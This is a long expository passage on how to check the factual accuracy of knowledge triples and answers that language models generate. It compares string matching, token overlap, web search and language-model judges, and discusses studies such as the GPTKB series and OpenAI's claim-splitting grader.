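Kamalloo and colleagues tested regular expressions on 444 questions from a 2002 competition, whose gold answers were already written as regular expressions. Matching against these patterns ranked seven modern systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of text-davinci-003, but it understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. The best system from 2002 scored higher than all seven under pattern matching, while people rated both versions of text-davinci-003 above it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points.

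People had to write those patterns with the right answers in mind. For millions of generated triples, a program would have to write the patterns from general rules that cover the different ways each fact might be worded on the web.

### Token overlap

Another approach is to count the words that two answers share. The usual measure, token F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers:

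F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer A + words in answer B).

The word-overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. For "citizens" and "ordinary citizens", it is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, so a pass mark of 0.6 correctly counts the pair as a match. "July 4, 1960" and "July 4, 1961" share two of their three words, so they score 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), also 0.67. Any pass mark that accepts "ordinary citizens" therefore also accepts the wrong date.

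In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared string-matching scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight models. The average correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a pass mark of 0.5. They also tried five other pass marks, and the most lenient gave the highest correlation, 0.45. The best model judge reached 0.85. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks models for lists of facts, people graded 3,313 list items, and a model judge again agreed with them more often than a pass mark on a word-overlap score did.

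F1 works poorly on search results because even a perfect match is only a small part of the text. A three-word object found in a 40-word window scores 2 × 3 / 43, or 0.14. A program could instead measure the share of the object's words that appear anywhere in the window. "National Basketball Association (NBA)" then scores 75% on a text that gives the full name without the abbreviation. But "University of York" scores 100% on a text about someone who studied at the University of Leeds and later moved to York.

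Cohen and colleagues used token F1 for a different purpose, to remove duplicate facts from their graphs. They deleted a fact if its F1 with another fact was above 0.85. This rule catches the basketball triple with and without "(NBA)", because the two versions have an F1 of 0.92 when compared as whole triples. It could also delete true facts that are not duplicates. One of their prompts lists Harvard Law School and Columbia Law School among the places where Ruth Bader Ginsburg studied. As triples, these facts are each eight words long and differ in only one word, so their F1 is 0.875 and the rule would delete one of them before any search takes place.

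### Dates and numbers

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the gold answer is "8 September 2010" and the model answers "September 8, 2010". String matching rejects the model's answer, as would most of the rules above, because the words are in a different order. A program can fix this by converting every date to a standard form, such as 2010-09-08. But a date such as "03/04/2010" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so a program that assumes the wrong convention will reject a correct date or accept a wrong one.

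Units cause similar problems with numbers. In Ho and colleagues' human-graded sample, none of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched the key exactly, even though the model judges rated Llama among the best. A typical mismatch was "93.5%" where the key had "93.5". Ignoring units would fix that, but it would also accept a height of 300 feet when the text gives 300 metres.

A program needs a tolerance to accept rounded numbers. People in the 2023 study accepted "about 3.99 degrees" for "3.97 degrees", and a tolerance of 1% would do the same. But it would also wrongly accept the year 1530 for 1524. The program therefore has to identify what kind of number it is comparing, which it may be able to infer from the relation.

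Each rule still misses some cases. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) mentions fractions written as decimals and obvious units left out, and uses a model judge instead of trying to list every variation. In *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a program first matches cleaned-up strings and sends only the unmatched items to a model. The model may accept aliases, translations and minor spelling differences, but must answer "false" in doubtful cases.

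### Granularity

None of these repairs works for (Marble Arch, country, United Kingdom). Adding "England" to the aliases of the United Kingdom would make it pass, but "United Kingdom" would then also match "England", so the false triple (Edinburgh Castle, country, England) would pass on a text that places the castle in the United Kingdom.

A one-way rule is better. A program with a list of which places lie inside which others can accept an object when the text names a part of it, and reject it when the text names only something larger. For example, it would accept "United Kingdom" when the text says "England", but not the reverse.

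Accepting a larger region in place of a smaller one works only for some relations. Something located in Scotland is also located in the United Kingdom, but Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, not of the United Kingdom, and the same rule would accept (Edinburgh, capital of, United Kingdom).

People also disagree about when a less specific answer should count. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "Orlando, Florida" and "Camping World Stadium" as the place where a football game was held. Wang and colleagues' guidelines accept "Canada" as the place where the television series about Oak Island was filmed, unless the question calls for more detail. A grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) allows aliases, abbreviations and different date formats, but tells the judge to give no credit for broader or narrower answers. Under that prompt, "United Kingdom" would be wrong if the key said "England".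 Whether such a rejection is an error depends on what the designer of the check counts as knowing the fact, so the designer has to decide that before measuring the check's error rate.

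## How wrong answers pass and how the search itself fails

A containment match accepts a false triple whenever its object appears in the retrieved text for some other reason. This seems uncommon with a 40-word window, since only 4.1% of the accepted triples that Cohen and colleagues inspected were wrong. The risk grows with the amount of text and also depends on the object.

### Four ways to match by accident

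The following passage is invented:

> Elsa Brandt was born in New York to a German dentist. She studied in Vienna and taught chemistry in Atlanta, Georgia. Contrary to several obituaries, she never won the Priestley Medal.

The passage has 31 words, so it would fit in the window. Every false triple in the table would pass a containment match against it.

| False triple | Why it passes |
|---|---|
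| (Elsa Brandt, place of birth, Vienna) | Vienna appears in another relation, as the place where she studied |
| (Elsa Brandt, award received, Priestley Medal) | The sentence denies that she won it |
| (Elsa Brandt, place of birth, York) | "York" is part of "New York" |
| (Elsa Brandt, country of citizenship, Georgia) | This Georgia is the American state, not the country |

A program could try to rule out Vienna by requiring a word such as "born" close to the object. But it would then reject a correct birthplace if the text read "a native of Vienna".

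This kind of match probably happens more often than it would by chance, because a model's wrong answers are often related to the subject. For example, the crawler produced the false triple that computer science is named after Alan Turing. Many writers call Turing the father of the field, so a short introduction to computer science could easily contain his name and appear to confirm the triple.

Negation can also let a wrong answer pass. A page that corrects a popular mistake has to mention it, so string matching can count the page as support for the mistake, which a model may have learned elsewhere on the web. Rejecting every match near "not" or "never" would wrongly reject sentences that do support an answer, such as "She won not only the Priestley Medal but also a Nobel Prize".

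Requiring a match to begin and end at word boundaries does not stop "York" from matching "New York", because "York" is a separate word there. The program would have to recognise whole names, and even that would not distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the US state. Shared names can confuse people too. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes annotators who disagreed about the statement "City of Men is a TV series" because a film has the same name.

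### Why short and common objects are most exposed

Numbers, countries and occupations are especially likely to match by accident. If the matcher ignores word boundaries, 4 matches "2004", and even if it respects them, 4 can match a count of something else. A biography may name several countries where the person lived or worked. An occupation may belong to a relative, so the false triple (Elsa Brandt, occupation, dentist) would also pass on the invented passage.

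Suppose an object appears by accident in a share q of passages, and the check reads n passages. If the passages are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a country name has a 5% chance of matching any one passage (q = 5%), the chance of at least one match is 40% with ten passages and 92% with fifty. For a rare surname with q at 0.01%, the chance is 0.5% with fifty passages. Real web pages often copy each other, so the chance would rise more slowly, but reading more text is still riskier for country names than for rare surnames.

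A string test can also match text that Google adds to the results. Some results include a line such as "Missing: career plays", which lists query words that the page lacks. Zhao and colleagues remove these lines because they often lead to false acceptances. If the query includes the object, as it did for GPTKB in 2024, the object can appear in such a line. A string test would then accept the triple because of a notice that the page lacks the object. The 2023 check mostly avoids this problem because its query leaves the object out.

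### When the needed text never arrives

Other errors happen before the matching starts, because the retrieved text lacks the necessary information.

A search may fail because the query is too vague. The 100 main seeds that Cohen and colleagues used include paintings called "Landscape" and "Portrait of a Man" and a band called "Frailty". A query such as "Landscape creator" does not identify a particular painting. Some relations also make poor queries. One of the crawler's worked examples gives "follows" as a relation for the year 1585, which would produce the query "1585 follows". People labelled all the one-hop triples about the seeds, so these names did little to distort the published figures, but a fully automatic check would have to handle them.

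A checker may also use the wrong page. FActScore, a checker that Min and colleagues published in 2023, compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page supports this, but Flaherty's does not.

For a rare subject, no single page may contain the answer. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) construct an example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only one important word with the claim, "France", and would share none with a query that left out the claim's object.

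Finally, a snippet may end before it reaches the fact, just as a 40-word window may. One snippet about the film *City of God* lists nominations for best director, adapted screenplay and film editing, then ends in the middle of a line. A reader would count three Academy Award nominations, but the film received a fourth, for cinematography.

Together, these problems can greatly change a precision estimate. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) retrieved Wikipedia documents once for each biography and checked every claim in it against them. The six models tested had a precision of 6.3% to 14.1%. Zhao and colleagues also used the 183 people from the FActScore benchmark, but they ran a separate Google search for each fact that Wikipedia did not support. They measured a precision of 94.5% for GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% for those of about 500 words.

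The studies tested different models, but it is hard to believe that GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 13.3% in the 2026 study, is so much worse than GPT-4o. A more likely explanation is that the search retrieved too little evidence. The documents that Jafari and colleagues retrieved yielded an average of 11.4 distinct facts per person, while the models made 2.5 to 3.3 times as many claims. For every model, "not supported" was the most common label, well ahead of "contradicted".

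### Two cases of misleading snippets

Zhao and colleagues compared their checker, BAFE, with Wei and colleagues' 2024 checker, SAFE. SAFE runs five Google searches for each fact and keeps the top three snippets from each. BAFE first compares the fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support it, BAFE runs one Google search and keeps the titles and snippets of the top five results. Both use a language model as the judge. BAFE's verdicts matched human judgements on 89% of facts, compared with 84% for SAFE.

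In one case, SAFE checked the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays throughout his career. The snippets it found described Gasalla as an actor, comedian and theatre director and listed several film and television titles. Some also ended with "Missing: career plays". None explicitly mentioned a stage career, and SAFE marked the true statement as unsupported. Gasalla's Wikipedia page supports the statement with details that would not all fit in one snippet. Over several paragraphs, it describes drama school, a start in the theatre as an understudy in 1964 and a café-concert production in 1966.

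In the other case, SAFE rejected the true statement that *City of God* was nominated for four Academy Awards. Three of its five searches returned the same text, which began "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA." The 50 nominations are the film's total from all awards, but SAFE counted them as Academy Award nominations. BAFE's search returned the same snippet, but also one from Wikipedia with the correct number.

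Zhao and colleagues attribute SAFE's error to the repetition. That is plausible, but SAFE's printed results also lack any snippet with the right number, which could explain the error on its own. BAFE also had page titles, so comparing the two systems cannot separate these causes.

A containment match on the repeated snippet would have done no better, because it would have accepted the false triple (City of God, Academy Award nominations, 50) and rejected the true one with "four" as its object. If the model had written "4", the true triple would have passed, but only because the snippet contains "2004".

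### More searches often find the same pages

Searching again may not find missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues observed that SAFE's extra queries often returned duplicates and did not consistently find more relevant information. They did not measure how often this happened, but it is one reason BAFE uses a single query.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested extra searching more systematically. They used a small language model to check 293 claims, first against small collections of the evidence human annotators had used, then against full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With the small collections, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. With the full collections, the accuracy of the same single search fell by 17 to 29 points.

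Several ways of searching further, such as asking the model what was missing or letting it plan a list of questions, failed to recover the lost accuracy. An agent that could run up to six searches per claim showed no clear gain either, including on another 714 Wikipedia claims. This is partly because the judge can read only eight passages, so a newly found passage can push out one it needed.

Extra searches can still help. Pavlíček and colleagues cite work by McCleary and Ghawaly, who found that question-answering accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. They also cite Tian and colleagues, whose web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims derived from Wikipedia. Extra searches are most useful when they reach different sources, which rewording a query may not achieve.

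### Facts that go out of date

Cohen and colleagues published the triple (Boston Celtics, championships, 17) in 2023, when it was true. The Celtics won their eighteenth title in 2024 and still had 18 in December 2026. CBS News' *Knicks look to defend championship title as season begins* (2026) confirms that the New York Knicks were the latest champions.

If someone reran the check now, the first 40 words would probably give the number as 18. The program would not find "17" and would mark the triple incorrect, even though the model's answer was right at the time. A triple with 18 as its object, which would have been false in 2023, would pass.

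The old triple could still pass by accident. The Celtics won their 17th title in 2008, and a plain substring check finds "17" in "17th". The team has also retired the shirt number 17, so a check against a whole page about the team might find the number there.

Someone who wants to know what the model had learned should judge the old triple by the facts at the time of training, but someone who wants to use the triples today should judge it by current facts and would need to remove or update it. A triple without a date does not show which standard applies. Running an old check again therefore mixes changes in the world with changes in the search results, which can change even when the fact stays the same.

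### Search services that change or close

Programs that search the web usually depend on an interface that a company can change or withdraw. Microsoft retired its public Bing Search interfaces on 11 August 2025. According to Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs*, many developers had relied on them for results tailored to the user's location. Such results can differ between two people who send the same query on the same day.

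Google no longer accepts new customers for its equivalent, and its *Custom Search JSON API* page gives a shutdown date of 1 January 2027. Existing customers get 100 free queries a day and pay $5 per thousand after that, up to 10,000 a day. At one query per triple, checking the roughly 8,600 two-hop triples from the 2023 study would take one day and cost about $43, and checking the 100 million triples in GPTKB v1.5 would take about 27 years.

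Access to the replacement depends on how much of the web a customer needs to search. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, Google directs customers who need up to 50 websites to one set of products and asks those who need the whole web to register their interest in another. Fifty websites might be enough for checking facts about films, but not for a crawler that can move from a film to a plant or a village.

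Researchers can also buy Google results from companies that collect them automatically, but the legal position is unsettled. Google announced in December 2025 that it was suing one of these companies, SerpApi, for circumventing its security measures (DeLaine Prado, *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, 2025). A federal judge dismissed every claim in July 2026 but allowed Google to revise some of them (PPC Land, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, 2026). Schwartz reported in November that Google had lost again and had another 21 days to amend its complaint (*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, 2026).

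Changing the search service can also change the text that the check reads, even if both services search Google. Octoparse, which itself sells search results, points out that Google's public results page includes AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, and that Custom Search never returned this full page. If an AI Overview comes first, a check that keeps the first 40 words compares one model's answer with another's.

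### Pages that models wrote

A language model may also have written the web pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes AI-generated content as already prevalent online and notes that AI systems are retrieving it. A web check assumes that the text is independent of the answer, but if a model's mistake ends up on a web page, the page can later appear to confirm the same mistake.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated what happens as such pages accumulate. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions, then added twenty articles by GPT-5-nano to each set, one at a time. The model wrote them by combining the original pages in the style of a website trying to rank highly.

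By the end, machine-written articles made up 67% of the documents but about 80% of the top ten search results. Another copy of the model answered questions from these results, and its accuracy stayed at around 68% to 70%. A model judge rated 67% of the new articles correct, compared with 52% of the original pages from Google.

Machine-written text is less independent than human-written text, though not necessarily less accurate. If twenty articles repeat a claim from one mistaken page, they provide no more evidence than that page. A check that counts results that contain the object would treat them as twenty confirmations.

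Yu and colleagues also tested articles in which a model had deliberately replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. With a standard word-matching ranker, these articles' share of the top ten places peaked at 24% halfway through the simulation and was 19% at the end. A language-model ranker kept almost all of them out. Even with the word-matching ranker, the model that answered the questions hardly ever cited them. But a containment match would accept any wrong name that appeared in both the triple and one of these articles.

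The simulation does not measure how common either kind of article is on the real web, because the researchers chose the proportions. The danger is probably greatest for subjects few pages cover, where a single machine-written page may be most of what a search finds.

### What a checker should store

Because the web and the search services change, a checker should at least store the query, the date, the text and the verdict for each triple. This invented record shows what that could look like for the Celtics:

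```
triple:   (Boston Celtics, championships, 17)
query:    Boston Celtics championships
date:     2023-01-15
service:  Google web search, United States
text:     The Boston Celtics have won 17 NBA championships ...
rule:     containment, first 40 words
verdict:  correct
```

With this record, anyone can see that the verdict was reasonable in 2023, even though a new search would give 18. They can also apply a better decision rule to the old text without searching again. At about six bytes per word, storing 40 words for each of 100 million triples would take roughly 24 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

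Keeping whole pages takes more space but makes it possible to test a longer window. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a benchmark that stores the complete pages its searches retrieved, so that researchers can repeat an evaluation after the online sources change.

The verdict needs storing even when the text is available, because identical requests to a language-model judge can produce different verdicts, as Pavlíček and colleagues found. Their stored text also helped them locate errors that would otherwise look like failed searches. In one case, the search found a sentence that directly refuted the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's written reasoning was correct, but its verdict field read "supported". A later automatic rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

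A checker should also record when it could not open a page. *LongSearchEval* (2026) describes a system that retries a faulty saved page before deciding, and records timeouts and blocked access separately from pages that load but do not support the claim. Without that distinction, a website that blocks automated visitors would make true claims look unsupported.

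## Letting a language model read the search results

A language-model judge can replace the string test. A program still searches the web and keeps some of the text, but it then asks a model whether that text entails the triple. The model returns a label, such as "supported" or "not supported". A containment match ignores the relation after the search, whereas a judge can use the relation to tell a person's birthplace from the city where they studied.

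### What the judge receives

The GPTKB series adapted a prompt from *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024). The model reads a triple and a snippet, then chooses one of three answers: the snippet contains direct proof of the triple, it contains some indications that the triple is true, or the triple definitely does not follow from it. The program accepts a triple only if the model chooses "direct proof". Accepting "some indications" as well would reduce false rejections but let more false triples through.

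In one example, the program checked whether Václav Havel, the former Czech president, had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. It searched Google for the triple's subject, relation and object, excluded Wikipedia, and took the top five results. It then gave Llama 3 70B one paragraph at a time and stopped reading a page once a paragraph confirmed the triple. Adam and Kliegr split the pages into paragraphs because Han and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant text around a passage could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 48%.

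The prompt is meant to keep the judge from relying on its own memory. Without a snippet, Llama 3 70B wrongly denied that Havel had received another award, the Concordia Prize. It accepted the triple when given a snippet listing Havel's awards, which came from a page about his birth chart on a site called Ask Oracle. An entailment judgement tests only whether the text supports the triple, so a judge can correctly accept a triple based on an unreliable page.

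In one of its prompts, *KGValidator* (2024) instead gives the model no retrieved text and tells it to use its "vast knowledge of the world", consider synonyms and allow for a range of correct answers. A judge with this prompt would easily handle "NBA", but the check would compare one model's memory with another's, so a false triple would pass if both models had learned the same mistake.

Adam and Kliegr tested their own prompt on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones, with text from research abstracts as the evidence. Of the statements the language model accepted, 88% were true, but it accepted only 44% of the true statements. These figures imply that it also accepted about 6% of the false ones. At those rates, if 80% of a set of facts were true, the model would accept only 36% of the set. Failed web searches did not cause the rejections, because the abstracts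 came with the dataset.

For the first GPTKB, Hu and colleagues treated entailment as a task language models had generally solved, citing the 92% accuracy that older models had reached by 2020 on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The biomedical result suggests that entailment was harder on technical text, at least for Llama 3 70B with this prompt.

### The basketball and Marble Arch triples

The two true triples rejected by Cohen and colleagues' string test show what a judge adds. Suppose a search about the Boston Celtics returns this invented sentence: "The Celtics play their home games in Boston and compete in the NBA." The judge has to recognise that "compete in" describes the team's league, then match "NBA" to the object, "National Basketball Association (NBA)". The bracketed abbreviation made the string test fail, but it helps the judge make this match. If the object were only "National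 Basketball Association", the judge would have to recognise the abbreviation or work it out from the initials.

For (Marble Arch, country, United Kingdom), suppose the text places the arch in London, England. To confirm the triple, the judge must also use the knowledge that England is part of the United Kingdom, which the prompt may or may not allow. A judge that accepts only direct proof could reasonably choose "some indications", and the program would then reject the triple, as the string test did.

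A better prompt would let the judge use general knowledge about names, units and geography, but not facts about the subject from its training data. This is hard to enforce for a famous subject such as Marble Arch, because the training data probably includes its location in the United Kingdom. A tester could replace Marble Arch with an invented monument. The judge should accept the triple if the text places the monument in England, because that requires only general geography, but accepting it when the text gives no location would be a guess.

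The judge that Giordano and Razniewski used was right not to place Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat based on passages that named only Kolkata, because being in Rajarhat implies being in Kolkata but not the reverse.

A careful judge would also reject all four false triples about the invented chemist Elsa Brandt, which the string test accepted. But judges can misread relations. Adam and Kliegr cite an experiment in which Han and colleagues reversed the two sides of a relation and ChatGPT detected the error only 30% of the time. A judge with that weakness could accept (Malia Obama, child, Barack Obama) from a text that correctly says Malia is Barack's daughter.

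### From 31% to 92.8% in the GPTKB series

The three versions of GPTKB report very different shares of true triples. Each figure comes from an automatic check of 1,000 triples.

| | First version (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that produced the triples | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Size | 101 million triples | 100 million triples | 38.4 million triples |
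| Search | Subject and object, top five snippets | Web search similar to 2024 | Queries written by the judge |
| True or entailed | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | – | 1.2% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

For the first version, Hu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and added a "false" label to Adam and Kliegr's prompt. The judge labelled most triples "plausible", meaning that the snippets fitted the triple without stating it. Precision would be 31% if all of those triples were false and 92% if all of them were true.

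Part of this uncertainty probably arose because the query left out the relation. For example, pages that mention both Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey might not name his wife, so the judge could neither confirm nor contradict the false triple in which Winfrey is his spouse. A search for "Barack Obama spouse" would bring up Michelle Obama, so the judge could label the triple false.

The same judge was much more decisive about whether entities existed. Given five search results for each name, it rated 74% of the entities verifiable, 9% plausible and 17% unverifiable. The unverifiable ones included apparently invented characters such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV". Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o-mini generally has a grasp of entities but has more difficulty with the relationships between them. The 61% is weak evidence for that, because the snippets may have left the relationships out.

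*GPTKB v1.5* reports that the share of true triples more than doubled and the share of false ones nearly tripled. A better model should produce fewer false triples, so a better model alone can hardly explain both changes. The check evidently judged many more triples to be either true or false. The meaning of "plausible" also seems to have changed. In 2024 it covered triples that the snippets did not settle, whereas the undecided triples in version 1.5 were mostly ones with incomprehensible parts.

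Ghosh and colleagues later put the accuracy of GPT-4.1's knowledge at 75%, which they described as significantly lower than results on popular benchmarks. Part of that gap could come from the method, since scoring a benchmark doesn't require finding web evidence for each answer.

For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues gave the judge a triple and a description of its subject. The judge searched for evidence through the Brave search service, then chose a label in a separate step. It labelled a triple true if web sources directly supported it, plausible if they were consistent with it, implausible if they were inconsistent with it, and false if they contradicted it. In a smaller check, people judged a similar share of triples to be true.

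The last two labels are hard to tell apart, since a source that is inconsistent with a triple would normally contradict it. A human annotator labelled the triple (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station) implausible. It names two stations but gives no distance, so "incomplete" would describe it better. Different judges could easily label such a triple differently.

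For very popular subjects, the 2024 prompt also suggested a higher number of facts (50 to 100 or more) than the version 2.0 prompt (25 to 50 or more). Asking for fewer facts can raise precision, because the model can leave out those it is less sure of. When Giordano and Razniewski made a similar reduction, the share of supported triples rose from 54.9% to 58.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 34.1% to 35.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. These gains are small, but they don't reflect any progress in the models.

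The results did depend on the model, however. In 2024, Hu and colleagues also compared three models on sets of about 20,000 entities each. Web evidence supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. This comparison is fairer than one across the series because the sets were similar in size and were evaluated in the same study. Sampling also affected the results, as GPT-4o-mini scored 38% on the first five layers of its crawl but 31% overall.

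To measure progress across the series, someone would need to draw new samples from all three versions and check them with the same judge, search method and labels. With 1,000 triples from each version, that would take only 3,000 verdicts.

### How the verdicts depend on the judge

Hu and colleagues compared Llama 4 Scout, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on version 2.0. The table gives their full results. Its "implausible" column is 100% minus the sum of the three published figures.

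| Judge | Queries | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed templates | 79.9% | 0% | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | Its own | 76.2% | 19.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own | 83.9% | 11.7% | 3.0% | 1.4% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference in false rates to the queries, which is reasonable because a fixed template can produce a poor query for an unusual relation. But a poor query should leave a judge with too little evidence, which would be a reason to answer "plausible", and Llama 4 Scout never gave that label.

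Another possible explanation is that Llama 4 Scout labels a triple false when evidence is missing. It gave a label other than "true" to 20.1% of the triples, which is between Gemini's 16.1% and Opus's 23.8%, so the large difference in false rates could come mainly from how it uses the labels.

The judge and the query method changed together, so separating their effects would take another test on the same triples. Opus could judge the search results from the fixed templates. If it then labelled about 20% of the triples false, the queries would explain the difference. If it still labelled most of the doubtful triples plausible, the judge would explain it. Llama 4 Scout could also judge the text that Opus found.

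Opus and Llama 4 Scout could each accept nearly 80% of the sample and still disagree about many individual triples.

### Telling the judge who the subject is

The judge's ratings also depend on whether it is given a description of the subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judge was given only the triple. The share rated plausible rose from 5.5% to 10.3%, and the share rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

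A description of the subject can prevent confusion between things with the same name. GPTKB 2.0 contains both the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich*. Without a description, a judge might read (Munich, director, Steven Spielberg) as a claim about the city and reject it. For some names, a search has little chance of finding the right subject without more context. The knowledge base has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1".

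The size of the fall is uncertain because the number of judges may also have changed. All four figures without the description match the averages of the three judges in the table above. For example, 79.9%, 76.2% and 83.9% average 80.0%. Most of the 7.7% labelled false therefore seems to come from Llama 4 Scout. If the 92.8% came from only one judge, the comparison mixes the effect of the description with a change of judge. Even so, the highest rate from any judge without the description was 83.9%, which is 8.9 points below 92.8%.

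Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions carry their own risk, because GPT-5.1, the model under test, wrote them as well as the triples. One description says that John Martin represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress, the assembly that governed the American colonies during the Revolution. A person who checked whether this John Martin existed judged it only "plausible". If GPT-5.1 also produced a triple saying that he represented South Carolina, a judge could mistake the description for evidence and accept the triple.

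GPT-5.1 used a triple that mentioned an entity when writing the entity's description, then used that description when listing more facts about the entity. A false triple could therefore lead to a false description, and then to more false triples that agree with the description. A judge that relies on the description would find all of these triples consistent with it.

A checker could reduce this risk by giving the judge only a few identifying words. For example, "a 2005 film" distinguishes the film *Munich* from the city and contains little that could support another triple. The checker could also instruct the judge to use the description only to identify the subject, not as evidence. A tester could check whether this works by putting deliberate mistakes in some descriptions and counting how often the judge accepts triples that repeat them.

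### Supported, contradicted or neutral

For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski first collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each entity and divided the text into passages of at most 500 characters. For each triple, the program retrieved the ten most relevant passages and passed them to Gemma 4 26B, which labelled the triple supported, contradicted or neutral.

Every model was therefore checked against the same collection of documents, which a later search could not change. The evidence could still be missing from the ten passages, even when another passage in the collection stated the fact.

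The prompt requires the judge to answer "neutral" if some passages support a triple and others contradict it. One model wrote that the cinematographer Robbie Ryan was born in 1977, and the judge marked this as contradicted because Wikipedia gives 1970. If one of the ten passages had given 1977, the judge would have had to answer "neutral", even if the other nine had given 1970.

Under this rule, a judge should not accept a false triple just because several pages copy the same mistake, as long as at least one passage gives the correct answer. But a single mistaken page can also change the verdict on a true triple from supported to neutral. The prompt marks each passage as coming from Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web, but a conflicting passage from either source is enough to block a verdict. Retrieving more passages makes a conflict more likely, so it can lower the share of triples judged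 supported even when it adds useful evidence.

Which model looks better can depend on how neutral triples are counted. The passages supported 44.5% of the triples from Llama 4 Scout and contradicted 18.2%, compared with 16.4% and 7.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama is clearly ahead if neutral triples count as failures, but Gemma is ahead if only contradicted triples do. Leaving out the neutral triples makes the two almost equal, with 71% of Llama's remaining triples supported and 69% of Gemma's. This comparison covers less than a quarter of Gemma's triples, so it is weak evidence about Gemma's output as a whole.

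Giordano and Razniewski also used the judge to count how many facts from the documents a model had mentioned. Here the judge sometimes seemed to require almost the same wording. One model described the Ramal de Braga in Portugal as a railway line and listed its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not count this as covering the fact that it is a branch line. The description alone does not entail that fact, since many railway lines are not branches. But "ramal" is Portuguese for "branch line", so a judge that took the meaning of the name into account could have counted the fact as covered.

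Some earlier experiments in the same study used Llama 4 Scout as the judge. Giordano and Razniewski warn that the absolute scores from those experiments cannot be compared with the main results. The same caution applies to the GPTKB series, where other things changed besides the judge.

### Splitting long answers into claims

A crawler produces triples, but most people ask models questions and receive paragraphs. A paragraph can contain both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text would not show which statements are true. Checkers for long answers therefore split the text into claims and judge each one separately.

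OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the full prompts for one such method. Its example is a two-sentence answer to the question of who Barack Obama is, which becomes six claims:

- Barack Obama is an American politician.
- Barack Obama is an attorney.
- Barack Obama served as the 44th President of the United States.
- Barack Obama served as president from 2009 to 2017.
- Barack Obama is a member of the Democratic Party.
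- Barack Obama was the first African American president in United States history.

Each claim has to make sense without the others, so "he" becomes "Barack Obama". The prompt also includes instructions to leave out fiction and anything irrelevant to the question, and to list each claim only once.

How a checker splits an answer affects the answer's score. If the answer had called Obama the 45th president, one of its two sentences would be wrong, an error rate of 50%. Counting claims instead would give one error in six, or 17%. Splitting "American politician" into two claims would reduce the rate to one in seven, or 14%. Error rates are therefore comparable only if the checker splits every model's answers the same way.

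OpenAI used its o3 model both to list the claims in an answer and to check them. The program divided the claims into batches of ten and gave each batch to another instance of o3, along with the original question and answer. This instance searched the web, up to three times per claim, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. It could use the same source for several claims, but had to explain each verdict and supply links and extracts as evidence.

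The grader sees the original answer because extracting claims from it can introduce mistakes. Suppose the answer is that Obama was a senator until 2008, but the extracted claim is that he is a senator. The claim is false even though the answer is correct. The prompt tells the grader not to count an error if the evidence contradicts only the extracted claim. However, showing the whole answer also gives the grader more text by the model under test, which it could mistake for evidence. The descriptions in GPTKB 2.0 have a similar drawback.

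OpenAI added another rule for models that answered without web access. If such a model wrote that no reliable information about a topic was available online, the grader had to ignore the statement, even if it was false, because the model had no way to look.

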